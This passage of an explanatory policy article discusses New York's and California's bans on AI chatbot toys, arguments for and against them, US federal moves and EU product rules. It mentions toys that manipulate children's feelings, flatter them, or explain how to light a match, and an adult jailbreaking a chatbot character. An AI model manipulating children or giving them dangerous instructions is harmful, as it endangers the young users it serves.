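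Supporters of the toy bans mostly argue that states need time to set safety standards. Ted Lempert, president of the advocacy group Children Now, said in a California State Senate press release that the moratorium let California "get safety standards right" before the toys reached children. Hochul said parents shouldn't have to worry about toys that manipulate children's feelings or invade their privacy, according to Anews' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years over child safety* (2026).

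Ilana Beller of the consumer group Public Citizen wants states to keep all chatbots with humanlike features from anyone under 18. She told Common Dreams that "we cannot rely on corporations" to decide what is safe for children to play with.

The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoriums on AI toys. It prefers safety studies and has written guidelines for companies that make the toys. California's retailers also opposed the state's ban, according to a California Legislature analysis.

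There is a good case for the bans when it comes to very young children, who can't recognise a bad answer, and toys like the Alilo bunny, which failed two years in a row. But Kumma and Miko 3 improved between PIRG's two tests, and a ban treats them the same as the bunny. A ban also removes much of a company's reason to keep improving its toys, at least for sales in states with a ban.

The argument that the laws buy time would be stronger if they assigned someone to use it. The first version of New York's bill required four officials to report within four years on the toys' risks and benefits, including how the toys produced unsuitable content and whether parents used the controls. Neither the amended bill nor California's law requires such a study. Hochul has promised wider AI safety proposals for early 2027, but the ban does not require anyone to write a standard for toys.

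In practice, New York's ban may work as a rather poor design standard. A company can comply by making its toy remember less and ask fewer questions about feelings. That should reduce attachment and keep a bad conversation from carrying over to the next day. These changes wouldn't stop the toy from explaining how to light a match, and the state's law on minors doesn't list household dangers either. California's required risk assessment is better suited to that problem because it covers any reasonably foreseeable physical harm.

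### Washington and Europe

No comparable federal law seems to exist. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, which would ban AI companions for minors, but the Associated Press reported a year later that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested their products and protected children. The agency uses this kind of inquiry to gather information, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It's unclear what the inquiry has led to.

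In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and his proposed federal law left room for state rules on child safety. A free-speech challenge may be the bigger threat to New York's law on minors, which restricts chatbots' opinions and flattery, because Garcia's case settled without resolving whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

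The European Union has no companion chatbot law like California's. Its AI Act generally requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and bans systems that exploit a child's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. New toy safety rules will apply from August 2030 and require manufacturers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health. So far, older privacy law has had the clearest effect on a companion app, when Italy's regulator used it against Replika.

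The EU's new product liability rules address provoked replies more directly. They apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and count software as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm. A court may reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault. This gives a company some defence against a claim by an adult who jailbroke its character, but probably much less against a claim on behalf of a four-year-old who asked a toy for matches.
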